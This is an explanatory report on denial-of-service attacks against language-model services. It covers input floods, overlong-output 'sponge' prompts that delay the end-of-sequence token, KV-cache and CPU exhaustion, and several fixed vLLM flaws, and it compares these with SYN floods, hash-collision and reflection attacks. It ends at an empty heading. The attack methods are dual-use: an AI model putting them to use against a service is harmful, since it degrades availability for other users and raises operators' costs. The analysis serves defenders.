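# Denial-of-service attacks on large language models: how floods of input exhaust a service, and how they differ from classic attacks

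## What is a denial-of-service attack, and how does a language-model service answer a request?

A denial-of-service (DoS) attack is an attempt to make a service unavailable to its users by exhausting a resource it needs, such as network capacity, server memory or processor time. Websites have faced such attacks since the 1990s. Services built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face them too. These services also depend on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the model's arithmetic and are scarce. Many customers share the same GPUs, so the more one customer uses, the less is left for the others.

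On November 8, 2023, ChatGPT users could not reach OpenAI's tools and got a message that the platform was at capacity, Kelly reported for CNN in *OpenAI says ChatGPT outages may be caused by targeted attack*. OpenAI's public incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), begins shortly after noon Pacific time. Engineers put in a fix within 40 minutes, but the outages came back. That evening OpenAI blamed "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack", meaning a DoS attack from many machines at once. It closed the incident about 25 hours after the first entry. OpenAI did not name an attacker or say which resource had run out.

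The cautious wording "reflective of" is justified because a subtle enough attack is in principle indistinguishable from a flash crowd, a sudden rush of honest visitors, as Handley and Rescorla (2006) point out in *Internet Denial-of-Service Considerations*, a survey for internet engineers. Broken links and misconfigured programs can also exhaust a service. TechNode's *DeepSeek implements fix after partial outage affects chat and API services* (2026) reports that users of the Chinese company's chatbot got server messages during an outage on October 15, 2026. Users can't tell from such a message whether an attack, a crowd or a fault caused the outage.

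Such an attack damages availability. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from an open-source security foundation, lists availability alongside two other aims of information security: confidentiality, which means keeping information from people who have no right to it, and integrity, which means guarding it against improper change or destruction. A DoS attack can leave both intact. OpenAI told CNN, for example, that the 2023 outage had compromised no user information. NIST's *availability*, a glossary page from the US standards agency, collects about a dozen definitions, most of which include the word "timely" or a similar term. One requires a service to respond "within an acceptable period of time". By that standard, a chatbot that takes ten minutes to begin a reply is unavailable, even if every machine behind it is running.

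### Traffic floods, SYN floods and botnets

The simplest classic attack fills the victim's network link. A link can carry only a fixed number of bits per second. When more arrive, the router in front of it has to discard some packets, and it has no way to distinguish customers' packets from the attacker's. Ordinary programs send more slowly when packets are lost, but the attacker's programs keep sending, so the flood takes up even more of the link.

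Surprisingly little traffic can overwhelm a small site. Cloudflare (2026), a company that filters traffic for a large part of the web, says 100 megabits per second can overwhelm a server or website. That is roughly the speed of a home broadband line. About a thousand times as much can knock most unprotected data centres offline. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in these thresholds because it sells protection against such attacks, but it also sees a great many of them.

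A SYN flood needs far less traffic because it targets a small table inside the server. Under TCP, the internet's standard protocol for reliable delivery, two computers open a connection in three steps. The client sends a SYN packet, the server replies with a SYN-ACK, and the client confirms with an ACK. Between the second and third steps the connection is half open, and the server has to store a record of it. The attacker sends SYNs, usually with forged return addresses, and never sends the ACK. *TCP SYN Flooding Attacks and Common Mitigations* (Eddy, 2007) explains that the operating system limits how many half-open connections it will hold for a given program, and that once bogus entries fill this table (the "backlog"), the server turns real visitors away. Entries expire after a while, 75 seconds in one of Eddy's examples, so the attacker has to keep refilling the table.

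Default backlogs at the time held between half a dozen and several dozen entries. A few dozen small packets every minute or so could therefore stop a server from accepting new connections, even when its network link carried almost no traffic.

Handley and Rescorla describe the SYN flood as essentially an attack on memory. Eddy's account is more exact. The attacker fills the backlog to its limit, which exists to protect the server's memory and generally does. Elsewhere in their survey, Handley and Rescorla make the general point that a cap that is too low makes the attacker's job easier, while one that is too high may let the machine crash.

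One well-connected computer can sometimes carry out an attack alone. CISA's *Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, uses the term DoS only for attacks from a single source. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the traffic comes from many sources, often a botnet, a group of hijacked computers under one operator's control. Using many sources gives the attacker more traffic and makes it harder to block, since no single address accounts for much of it.

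The U.S. Justice Department (2026) said that the operators of four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, had infected more than three million devices by March 2026. Most were video recorders, webcams and home routers, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks*, and the operators sold access to other criminals. The authorities disrupted all four botnets. Cloudflare (2026) counted 251 attacks above one terabit per second in the third quarter, down from 805 in the second, and suggested the police action as a possible reason. But Cloudflare dates the takedown to early 2026, and its own figures show such attacks rising about sixfold between the first quarter and the second, so the timing fits poorly. Most attacks are far smaller, and 98% of the network attacks Cloudflare blocked in the third quarter stayed under one gigabit per second.

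### The path of one request

All of the attacks above can also be used against a language-model service, because it has network links and connection tables like any other internet service. But once the service accepts a well-formed question, answering it takes a long chain of work.

**Arrival and tokenisation.** The request first reaches ordinary servers, which check the customer's account and any limit on how often the customer may send requests. Software on a central processing unit (CPU), a computer's general-purpose processor, then splits the text into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token is often part of a word, and each one has a number in the model's fixed vocabulary. In a chat, the input normally includes the earlier turns as well as the newest message.

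A model's context window is the number of tokens it can handle at once, counting both input and output. *CALVO* (2026), a paper on speeding up model services, puts the range for mainstream models at 128,000 to 2 million tokens. As a rule of thumb, a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so even a 128,000-token window can hold a full-length novel.

A scheduler decides when the request goes to a GPU. If the GPUs are busy or have no memory free for another request, the request waits in a queue.

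In the **prefill** stage, the model processes the whole input before writing anything. It handles the input tokens in parallel, which suits a GPU well, and how fast the GPU does arithmetic usually limits the speed of this stage. Prefill produces the first token of the answer. According to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026), a single long prefill can saturate a GPU.

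Prefill also fills the key-value (KV) cache, the GPU memory that holds intermediate results for every token of every request in progress. In each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token. It uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value holds the information they take from it. A token's key and value don't change as the text after it grows, so the service stores them. Without the cache, according to *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026), a survey of cache techniques, the model would have to repeat the calculation over the entire sequence for each new token. The stored keys and values occupy memory until the request ends.

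Services can also keep a cache between requests. If a new request starts with text the service has already processed, such as the earlier part of a chat, the model can reuse the stored keys and values and run prefill only on the new text. In a test in *CALVO*, loading a stored cache from another machine cut the wait for the first token by over 88% compared with recomputing it. If an attacker sends fresh text each time, the service has to process all of it.

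**Decode.** The model writes the rest of the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the GPU can't compute the tokens of a single answer in parallel, as it does with the prompt's tokens during prefill. For every token, the GPU must reread the model's parameters (the billions of numbers set in training) and the request's KV cache from memory, but it does comparatively little arithmetic on them. Memory reads therefore limit the speed of decoding, and much of the GPU's arithmetic capacity goes unused.

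At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The end-of-sequence (EOS) token marks the end of an answer, so the software stops generating when it picks that token. Models learn to produce it largely in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which turns a raw model into an assistant by training it on example instructions and answers. A raw model has learned only to continue text, and the SFT examples teach it what an answer looks like, including where to end one.

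The model may not produce the EOS token soon, so services also set an output cap, which is a maximum number of output tokens. The serving software counts the tokens outside the model, so the wording of a request cannot raise the cap. Software also turns the token numbers back into text for the user, often piece by piece while decode is still running. After the last token, the service frees the GPU memory the request was using.

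### Sharing a GPU

Reading the whole model from memory to produce one token for one person is wasteful. Services therefore run many requests together in a batch, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for each request. *GAUSS* (2026), which presents a simulator of model serving, describes total output rising with batch size until the GPU's arithmetic units are fully occupied.

Early systems used static batching, which processed a fixed group of requests and admitted no others until every request in the group had finished. Suppose a batch of four requests produces answers of 50, 60, 80 and 2,000 tokens. All four places are held for 2,000 steps. At one token per place per step, the batch could produce 8,000 tokens in that time, but it produces only 2,190, about 27%. The three users with short answers may receive them early, but everyone in the queue has to wait until the longest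 answer is finished.

Continuous batching, which the Orca system introduced, lets requests join and leave the batch at every step. In the example, a waiting request takes the first free place after step 50. This method is now standard, and it removes the easiest way for one long answer to delay other requests. The long answer still occupies its place in the batch and a growing share of the KV cache.

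Memory is the next limit. *LLM-Emu* (2026), a paper on emulating these systems, describes how vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, manages it. vLLM assigns cache memory in small fixed-size blocks as a request grows, much as an operating system does with ordinary memory, so it doesn't reserve space that a request may never use. If memory still runs short, vLLM can suspend a request and either move its cache elsewhere or discard the cache and recompute it later, which adds work when the service is already under strain.

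The prefill for a long input stalls answers already in progress. Many services now split the prefill into chunks and run each chunk alongside a decode step, using arithmetic capacity that decoding leaves idle.

Engineers track two numbers to see what users experience. Time to first token (TTFT) is how long a user waits before an answer begins. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average time between tokens once it has begun. *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation* (2025) treats TTFT as mainly a matter of prefill, which is fair for a service with capacity to spare. The clock starts when the request arrives, though, so on an overloaded service the time in the queue counts too and can be much the larger part. For an answer of *n* tokens, the whole wait is

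total time = TTFT + (*n* − 1) × TPOT.

With a TTFT of half a second and a TPOT of 0.03 seconds, an answer of 401 tokens takes 12.5 seconds. An answer of 10,001 tokens takes about five minutes and occupies a place in the batch for nearly all of that time.

### Two routes of attack

An attacker can overload a language-model service through its input or its output. In an input flood, the attacker sends a large volume of requests, or of very long requests, to exhaust the service. The flood lengthens the queue and adds work to tokenisation and prefill, and long inputs take up cache memory before the model generates any output. The attacker has to send all of that text and, on a paid service, pay for it.

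An overlong-output attack is a request designed to make a model produce an abnormally long answer or reasoning trace (the working that some models write out before they answer). The input can be short, since the load falls on decode. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) describes these attacks as delaying or preventing the EOS token, which ends the output. Some researchers call them "sponge" attacks. The operator's output cap still applies and limits how much computation one request can use.

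The two call for different defences. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that limits on how often a customer can send requests, typically around ten a minute, generally work against an attacker who sends a great many at once. These limits still allow requests at a low rate, because ordinary customers need to use the service. Li and colleagues sent their own 16-GPU test server five requests a minute, each designed to produce a very long answer. Throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal, and responses took up to 100 times as long. This result comes from one private installation. A large commercial service spreads its load over far more GPUs, so five requests a minute would be a much smaller share of its work.

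## How does a flood of input use up a model service's GPUs and CPUs?

A long input takes CPU time for tokenisation, GPU time for prefill and GPU memory for its keys and values. The resource that runs out first depends on how long the inputs are, whether the service has processed the text before, and how many CPU cores the operator has provided alongside the GPUs.

### GPU arithmetic

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, give the main cost of prefill as

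O(*L*²*d* + *Ld*²),

where *L* is the number of input tokens and *d* is the model's hidden dimension, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. The O means that the expression shows how the cost grows and leaves out constant factors.

The *L*²*d* term comes from attention, the step in which the model computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. Doubling the input length quadruples this work, because there are twice as many tokens and each has twice as many predecessors on average. The *Ld*² term comes mostly from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, so doubling the length only doubles their work. Total computation therefore grows roughly in proportion to length for short inputs and with the square of length for very long ones.

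Read literally, the expression puts the crossover at *L* = *d*. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, has a hidden dimension of 4,096, so attention ought to take over at about 4,000 tokens. The missing constants move that point a long way. The configuration file from Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, gives the size of every layer, which is enough to count the multiplications. Each layer multiplies every token by matrices with 11.5*d*² entries in all: 9*d*² in the feed-forward part, and 2.5*d*² to prepare the inputs to attention and combine its results. Attention itself adds about *Ld* multiplications per token, provided the software skips comparisons with later tokens, which the model ignores anyway. The total for one layer is

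*L*²*d* + 11.5*Ld*²,

and attention overtakes the rest at *L* = 11.5*d*, or about 47,000 tokens.

| Input length (tokens) | Attention's share of the arithmetic | Arithmetic relative to a 1,000-token input |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 1 |
| 8,000 | 15% | 9 |
| 32,000 | 40% | 53 |
| 128,000 | 73% | 466 |

Liu and colleagues also use a simpler rule, in which a provider's cost is proportional to the total number of tokens. This is accurate enough for inputs of a few thousand tokens, but at 32,000 tokens it underestimates this model's prefill cost by about 40%. Some newer models compare each token with only a selection of the earlier ones, which shrinks the *L*²*d* term, so the crossover occurs at a longer input length.

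### GPU memory

For each token, the KV cache takes

2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number.

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. Attention runs in several parallel units called heads. The KV heads are the ones with their own keys and values, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains.

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128, and it stores each number in 2 bytes, so its KV cache takes up 147,456 bytes per token. A token of English text takes about four bytes to send, so the GPU holds more than 30,000 times as much data as the sender transmitted.

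In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran this model on a GPU with 48 GB of memory and let vLLM use 90% of it, or 43.2 GB. The model files that Qwen publishes total 16.4 GB, which leaves 26.8 GB for the cache, enough for roughly 180,000 tokens. Less than a megabyte of text can contain that many tokens and fill the cache. An input of 32,000 tokens takes 4.7 GB, so five fit but a sixth does not. The true capacity is somewhat lower because the software also needs working memory.

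An ordinary exchange of 1,500 tokens, including both question and answer, takes about 0.2 GB of GPU memory. The same GPU can hold about 120 of these exchanges at once, and each 32,000-token input uses as much memory as 21 of them.

Qwen3-8B has 32 attention heads, and each group of four shares one set of keys and values, which already reduces the memory the cache needs. Without this sharing, the cache would be four times as large, and only one 32,000-token input would fit in the GPU's memory.

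Bigger models don't necessarily need a much bigger cache per token. *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook, uses the example of LLaMA 3-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B. With each number stored in one byte, its cache takes about 160 kB per token, hardly more than Qwen3-8B's. A 32,000-token sequence still needs 5.3 GB, and a batch of 240 such sequences would need 1.3 TB. Large services have that much memory, spread over many GPUs, so an attacker needs far more than six inputs to fill it.

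A nearly full cache also slows down decoding, since the GPU rereads it at every step. If the server were generating answers to all the cached requests in the example, the GPU would read 43.2 GB per step, including the model's parameters, compared with 16.4 GB on an almost empty server. Once the cache is full, new requests have to wait or the scheduler has to suspend running ones.

### Why waiting times explode near full load

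Response times can become intolerable while a service still has capacity to spare. A simple queue shows why. Take a server that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival, and finishes ten a second on average when it has work. Requests arrive at random and independently of one another. The gaps between arrivals and the times needed to serve them both follow the exponential distribution, which has many short values and a few long ones. Nobody gives up waiting, and the queue can grow without limit. Queueing theorists call this an M/M/1 queue, and its long-run mean response time, including the wait, is

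1 / (*μ* − *λ*),

where *μ* is the number of requests the server can handle per second and *λ* is the number that arrive.

With *μ* = 10, the mean response time is 0.2 seconds at 5 arrivals a second, 1 second at 9, and 10 seconds at 9.9. Going from 9 to 9.9 increases traffic by only 10% but makes responses ten times slower.

Requests sometimes arrive in bunches by chance, and the server can clear the resulting backlog only with the capacity that new arrivals leave spare. Suppose a server can handle 10 requests a second and a bunch leaves 20 extra requests in its queue. At 5 arrivals a second, the server clears them in about 4 seconds. At 9.9, it needs about 200 seconds, and more bunches will arrive in the meantime. Above 10, the queue keeps growing, so the wait has no long-run average. At 11, the queue grows by one request every second, so after ten minutes a new request has about 600 ahead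 of it and waits about a minute.

An attacker therefore has to supply only the difference between the legitimate traffic and the server's capacity. If customers already send 8 requests a second, another 1.9 will eventually raise the mean response time from half a second to 10 seconds. A server this close to capacity takes on the order of an hour to settle at that long-run average. A flood that exceeds capacity slows responses much faster.

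Several of these assumptions don't hold for real services. With continuous batching, a GPU works on many requests at once, and inputs can vary in length by a factor of a thousand. Greater variation lengthens waits even when the total load stays the same. Suppose 99 requests in 100 take 0.05 seconds each and the hundredth takes 5 seconds. The average is still about 0.1 seconds, and at 5 arrivals a second the server is idle half the time. But the mean wait before service begins rises from 0.1 seconds to about 1.3, because short requests get stuck behind long ones.

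The model also assumes that the server works at the same speed however long the queue gets, which is far from true on a machine with too few CPU cores.

### How tokenisation can leave GPUs idle

Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied performance, not attacks, in *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, but the load they put on vLLM looks much like an input flood. For the Llama models, they sent 8 or 16 requests a second, each with an input of up to 114,000 tokens and an output of one token. At the same time, they sent an ordinary 2,800-token request, which they called the probe, and measured its time to first token. They repeated the test with different numbers of CPU cores, from 5 to 32 on a machine using four GPUs.

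In some of the runs with few cores, the probe got no answer within the 200-second limit. Tokenising the load kept the CPU fully occupied, so it was late in handing work to the GPUs. Requests then stayed in the system longer while new ones arrived, which increased competition for the CPU and made the queue grow without bound. In the runs that finished, moving from the fewest cores to a generous number cut the probe's time to first token by a factor of 1.47 to 7.11 with the same GPUs.

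GPUs depend on the CPU this much because the CPU has to start the next round of computation at every decode step. It also handles jobs such as checking for the end-of-sequence token. *Blink* (2026), which proposes taking the CPU out of this loop, cites measurements in which CPU scheduling took up to half of the total response time on fast accelerators. Recent serving software runs the CPU's work while the GPU computes the current step, which hides the delay unless the CPU takes longer than the GPU.

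Using several GPUs for one model makes the problem worse, because they exchange results at each step and must all wait for the slowest. If the CPU is a millisecond late starting one of eight GPUs, the other seven lose a millisecond too. Chung and colleagues found that cutting the number of CPU cores from 32 to 6 changed the time taken by the GPUs' own calculations by no more than 1%, but made the exchanges between GPUs take 3.47 times as long. A standard monitoring tool counts a waiting GPU as busy, so an operator under attack could easily conclude that the service needs more GPUs when it needs more CPU cores.

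In a separate test, tokenisation accounted for up to about 80% of TTFT. Each request consisted of a long text that the service had already processed plus 256 new tokens, as when a software agent adds one result to a long history. The GPUs could reuse the stored keys and values for the old text, but the CPU had to tokenise everything again. If all the text had been new, the GPUs would have had far more to do and tokenisation's share would have been much smaller.

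Models that need less GPU work were easier to overload. Qwen3 30B, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, became overloaded at 2 to 4 requests a second, while the much heavier Llama 3.1 70B became overloaded at 8 to 16 on the same system. When the GPU finishes each step quickly, CPU work takes up a larger share of the total time. Large batches also remove some of Qwen3's advantage, because different requests use different parameters and the GPU has to read more of them.

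With a faster tokeniser, a configuration with few cores could handle 16 requests a second, a rate at which it had previously timed out, but it still timed out at 28. Adding cores is a cheap remedy, since the paper estimates that 16 more virtual cores raise the price of a rented eight-GPU server by about 1.5%. The paper also notes that jobs occupying a whole machine seldom run short of CPU, so the finding probably applies more to operators who rent part of a machine than to the largest AI companies.

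Parsing web requests also adds to the CPU load, but much less than tokenisation does, according to Chung and colleagues. Many services also run the text through a safety filter, often a smaller model that has to read the whole input and so takes longer on longer inputs.

### Flaws in serving software

Long inputs from honest customers also use up resources in all the ways described above. A flaw in the serving software can let a single request do far more damage, sometimes without using the GPU. Public databases list such flaws under CVE numbers, including several assigned to vLLM flaws in 2025 and 2026.

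NVD's *CVE-2026-34756* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one of the simplest attacks of this kind. Versions of vLLM before 0.19.0 set no upper limit on one numerical setting in a request. Someone without an account could send a single request with an enormous value, and the server would make millions of copies of the request in main memory. This blocked and then crashed the program that accepts requests, before anything reached the scheduler.

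Another group of flaws involves output formats. Customers often want answers in a strict format that other software can read, so they describe it with a grammar (a set of rules for what may follow what) or a regular expression (a compact pattern for matching text). The CPU compiles this description into a form it can check at every decode step, then rules out any token that would break the format. Some short patterns take exponentially long to compile. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how vLLM passed customers' regular expressions to its compilers with no time limit, so one request could hang a worker process indefinitely. The developers fixed this in version 0.24.0. About five weeks later, NVD's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026) listed a similar gap in another compiler that vLLM can use, which the developers closed in version 0.26.0.

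An input's size alone can be enough to tie up a service. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-58446*, one version of XGrammar, a library for enforcing output formats, contained a new optimiser so inefficient that a very large grammar could block the application for several minutes. Debian's *CVE-2025-46560* describes an early example of the problem in tokenisation. When preparing inputs with images or sound, some versions of vLLM expanded placeholders in a way that took time proportional to the square of the input's length. Attention also scales this way, but expanding placeholders doesn't require it.

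An upload size limit doesn't protect a server's memory if the software checks it too late. vLLM limits audio uploads to 25 MB by default, but some versions read the whole file into memory before checking its size, according to *CVE-2026-55646* from CERT.hr, Croatia's national response team. A caller could therefore use up the server's memory with a file over the limit.

Developers have fixed all of these flaws, and the advisories describe possible attacks but include no reports of actual ones. An operator who keeps the software up to date faces little risk from them. However, the regular-expression problem reappeared in a second compiler, which suggests that there will be other flaws.

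### Many short requests or a few long ones

An attacker could send 128,000 tokens to Qwen3-8B in one request or in 128 requests of 1,000 tokens. Tokenisation takes about the same work either way. The keys and values for the input take up 18.9 GB in both cases, if all the short requests are in memory together. But by the count above, prefill for the long request needs about 3.6 times as much arithmetic as prefill for the short ones combined.

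The short requests add load in other ways. The service has to accept, parse and schedule each one separately, give it a place in the batch and generate an answer to it. If each answer runs to 300 tokens, the 128 short requests produce 38,400 output tokens, while the long request produces 300. Most of the load then falls on decode, so the attack is no longer purely a flood of input.

Short requests can also exhaust a machine's memory if the software stores data for each one. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Xgrammar package* describes a 2025 case in which XGrammar kept every compiled output format in main memory for reuse, with no limit on the total. Many small requests, each with a new format, would eventually have filled the memory.

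Nobody seems to have measured floods of short and long requests on the same server, so this comparison rests on calculation. In practice, which flood uses more of the server's capacity may depend on the service's rate limits. Under a limit of ten requests a minute, an account can send 10,000 tokens a minute in 1,000-token requests or 1.28 million in 128,000-token requests. A limit on tokens per minute removes that advantage, though long requests still require more computation per token.

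### What limits a flood

A model's context window caps the size of one request. Qwen lists Qwen3-8B's window as 32,768 tokens, or 131,072 with a technique for extending it. One input of the extended length would take 19.3 GB, nearly three-quarters of the cache in the 48 GB example, so an operator with modest hardware has good reason to set a lower maximum. *LLM04*, an entry in a list of risks from the software-security foundation OWASP, includes floods of inputs sized to just reach the window. An attacker who wants to send more than the window holds needs more requests, which count against any limit on requests or tokens.

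Prefix caching lets a service reuse the keys and values it computed for earlier requests. According to Chung and colleagues, the cache can cover over 95% of each turn's input in long agent sessions. An attacker who sends the same long document repeatedly therefore gives the GPU little prefill to do after the first time. But in the models described here, a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it, so the service can reuse them only up to the first difference between the new text and the old. A change near the start makes the GPU recompute nearly everything after it. Caching doesn't reduce the CPU's tokenising work, since vLLM and similar programs have to tokenise the entire input before they can look for a match.

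Splitting prefill into chunks, a method that Wang and colleagues trace to a system called Sarathi-Serve, keeps a long input from freezing answers that are already under way. Suppose prefill for a 32,000-token input takes 8 seconds. If the GPU did it all at once, every other answer would stop for 8 seconds. If the GPU split it into 16 chunks of 2,000 tokens, the other answers would advance by one token about every half second. That is slow, though smaller chunks would make it smoother. The long input takes a little longer to process when it is split. Chunking doesn't reduce the arithmetic or memory that the input needs, so if inputs keep arriving faster than the GPU can process them, the queue still grows.

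## How is this like a classic denial-of-service attack, and how does it differ?

Attacks on model services, like classic DoS attacks, exhaust a resource that many people share. In attacks on model services, that resource is usually the GPUs rather than the network link or the connection table.

In both kinds of attack, the attacker tries to use fewer resources than the victim. GCVE's *Asymmetric Resource Consumption (Amplification)*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, describes systems that let an adversary cause excessive resource consumption "without requiring the adversary to invest equivalent work". A SYN packet takes almost no work to send but can hold a place in a server's connection table for over a minute. A long input is also easy to produce, since any text will do, but the GPU has to process every token.

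In both kinds of attack, other customers bear much of the harm, whether a router drops their packets or their requests wait for the GPUs. OWASP's 2023 definition of "Model Denial of Service" mentions worse service for both the attacker and other users, as well as higher costs for the operator.

### Input floods and HTTP floods

The classic attack most like an input flood is the HTTP flood, in which the attacker sends a website masses of ordinary page requests. (HTTP is the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages.) The attacker has to complete each connection before requesting a page, so forged return addresses, which work in a SYN flood, don't work here. Each request makes the server do some work, such as searching a database.

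Barracuda's *OWASP Top 10 API security risks* (2023) describes the same attack on APIs, the interfaces programs use to send requests to a service. The attacker sends many requests at once from one computer or rented cloud machines. If the service sets no limits, the requests can exhaust its memory, fill its network link or run until they time out. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* includes a nearly identical scenario for language models, in which a high volume of API requests uses up the computing power that legitimate users need.

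Both kinds of attack can get around caching. Many websites store finished pages so they don't have to rebuild them for each visitor, and attackers bypass this by adding random text to the page address. Changing the start of a long input defeats prefix caching in much the same way.

The main difference is that a request to a language model can take much more work to answer. An ordinary web server can answer thousands of simple requests a second. In the CPU tests described earlier, 8 to 16 long requests a second overloaded a four-GPU machine. A flood that would barely affect a website can therefore stop a model service.

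### Three proposed differences

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys "latency attacks", which make a neural network slower or more costly to run, in systems from self-driving cars to chatbots. It draws three contrasts between these attacks and classic DoS attacks.

Latency attacks use up the model's computation, including GPU time, memory bandwidth and energy, while classic traffic floods use up network capacity. Suppose an attacker sends Qwen3-8B ten 128,000-token inputs a minute. The text amounts to about 0.7 megabits per second, less than a hundredth of the traffic that Cloudflare says can overwhelm a server, so an operator watching only the network would see nothing unusual. Prefill for each input takes about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, by the count in the previous section. A GPU that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need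 66 seconds for one input, so ten inputs a minute would keep 11 GPUs busy.

Classic attacks can use up processor time and memory as well as network bandwidth. HTTP floods do this, and so do several older attacks described below. Attacks on model services are new in that they use up GPUs, which are expensive and hard to add at short notice.

Gu and colleagues consider the source of the attacker's leverage the most important difference. In their account, a classic attacker relies on volume, while a latency attacker sends a harmless-looking input of ordinary size that causes a disproportionate amount of work. Such an input gets past limits on the number and size of requests.

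That describes an overlong-output attack well, but not an input flood, which by definition depends on volume. The service can count a flood's tokens as they arrive. Attention gives the attacker some extra leverage if the tokens are sent in a few long requests, but the gain is modest (a factor of about 3.6 in the earlier comparison), and a size limit removes it.

Overlong-output attacks also need some volume, although longer answers greatly reduce the number of requests required. The number of requests in progress equals their arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes. Suppose a GPU can work on 120 requests at once. With the speeds used earlier, an answer of 401 tokens takes 12.5 seconds, so an attacker needs 576 requests a minute to keep the GPU full. An answer of 10,001 tokens takes about five minutes, so 24 requests a minute are enough. This assumes that the GPU has memory for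 all the long answers and doesn't slow down, which favours the defender. For a service with 1,000 such GPUs, the attacker would need 24,000 requests a minute, or 2,400 accounts if each may send ten a minute.

Latency attacks exploit computation that varies with the content of the input, which Gu and colleagues say classic defences don't take into account. During decoding, for example, nobody knows how much work a request will take until the model ends its answer or reaches the output cap.

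Prefill is much more predictable. In a standard model, 10,000 tokens of nonsense take the same arithmetic as 10,000 tokens of a novel, so the service can estimate the computation needed as soon as it has counted the tokens. Mixture-of-experts models, which Gu and colleagues point to, are one partial exception because they use only some of their parameters for each token. The text influences which parameters the model uses, and an uneven choice can overload some GPUs while others sit idle.

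For the operator, being able to predict how much computation a request will take matters more than the kind of hardware under attack. A service can reject an input that would take too much computation before processing it, but it can't tell as confidently whether a long answer is part of an attack, because a legitimate question may also need one.

### Complexity attacks

Overlong-output attacks resemble an older kind of attack, the algorithmic-complexity attack, which exploits the gap between a program's usual and worst-case running times. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) demonstrated such attacks on hash tables, which programs commonly use to store data.

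A hash table puts items into numbered buckets. The program calculates the bucket number from the item, so it can usually find an item by checking one bucket with only a few entries. If an attacker chooses items that all belong in the same bucket, the program may have to compare each new item with every earlier one. Storing *n* items then takes about *n*²/2 comparisons, or roughly 4 billion for 90,000 items.

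Crosby and Wallach tried this on two versions of the programming language Perl. For each version, they prepared about 90,000 strings of 24 characters, a little over 2 MB of text. Perl 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds to store the strings meant for it, but less than 2 seconds to store those meant for the other version. Finding both sets of strings took about an hour of computing, which an attacker could do once, in advance.

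They also attacked Bro, a program that monitors networks for intrusions. On their machine, Bro normally handled about 1,200 packets a second, but only 24 a second when the packets were chosen to collide. By sending 16 kilobits per second, less than a dial-up modem could carry, they made Bro drop 71% of its incoming traffic. The same kind of attack had much less effect on Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages. Loading about 143,000 addresses took 14.6 minutes instead of 10.6. A severe worst case in one component may have little effect on the whole program.

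*Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, part of a guide to secure programming, lists sorting routines and regular expressions as other targets. Some programs that match text against a regular expression try one way of fitting the text to the pattern, then go back and try another if it fails. With some patterns, each extra character doubles the number of attempts, so 30 characters can require about a billion. In the usual attack, the website's programmer wrote the pattern and the attacker supplies the text. The vLLM flaws in the previous section were worse in one respect, because customers could supply the pattern too.

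Gu and colleagues call hash-collision and regular-expression attacks the closest classic analogue to latency attacks. Like those attacks, an overlong-output attack uses a small, apparently valid input to trigger an unusually large computation. But doubling the number of colliding strings quadruples the work, while the work of generating text grows roughly in proportion to the number of output tokens, plus some extra for rereading a longer KV cache. The attacker gains by making the model take more steps, and the length of the prompt doesn't determine how many it takes.

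The remedies differ as well. Crosby and Wallach recommended universal hashing, in which the program uses a secret random key to choose its hash function, so an attacker can't predict which items will collide. This change barely affects honest users. Their paper contrasts cases where a poor algorithm causes the heavy computation with work that inherently requires it, such as the RSA decryption that some servers perform when setting up a secure connection. For that kind of work, other researchers had proposed making each client solve a computational puzzle first.

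Writing a long answer is closer to RSA decryption. Better software can reduce the computation each token requires, but some legitimate requests need thousands of tokens. The flaws in XGrammar and in vLLM's placeholder code are more like the hash-table flaws, since developers could fix them without taking anything away from customers.

### Reflection attacks and "amplification"

The word "amplification" comes from reflection attacks, which work differently. CISA's *UDP-Based Amplification Attacks* explains that UDP, an internet protocol that sends data without first setting up a connection, doesn't check return addresses. An attacker can therefore send a small request to a third party's server with the victim's address as the return address. The server sends its reply, which may be much larger, to the victim. By using many such servers, the attacker can direct far more traffic at the victim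 than their own connection could carry.

CISA defines the bandwidth amplification factor as the number of bytes in the reply divided by the number in the request, not counting packet headers. For DNS, which translates website names into network addresses, it lists a factor of 28 to 54. AWS's *UDP reflection attacks* gives the example of a 64-byte request that produces over 3,400 bytes of unwanted traffic. CISA lists 556.9 for NTP, which sets computers' clocks, and 10,000 to 51,000 for Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory.

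In an overlong-output attack, the service that amplifies the attack is also its victim, and the answer normally goes back to the attacker. The traffic is trivial, since an answer of 10,000 tokens is only about 40 kB of text. The damage comes from the computation needed to generate it.

### Two measures of amplification

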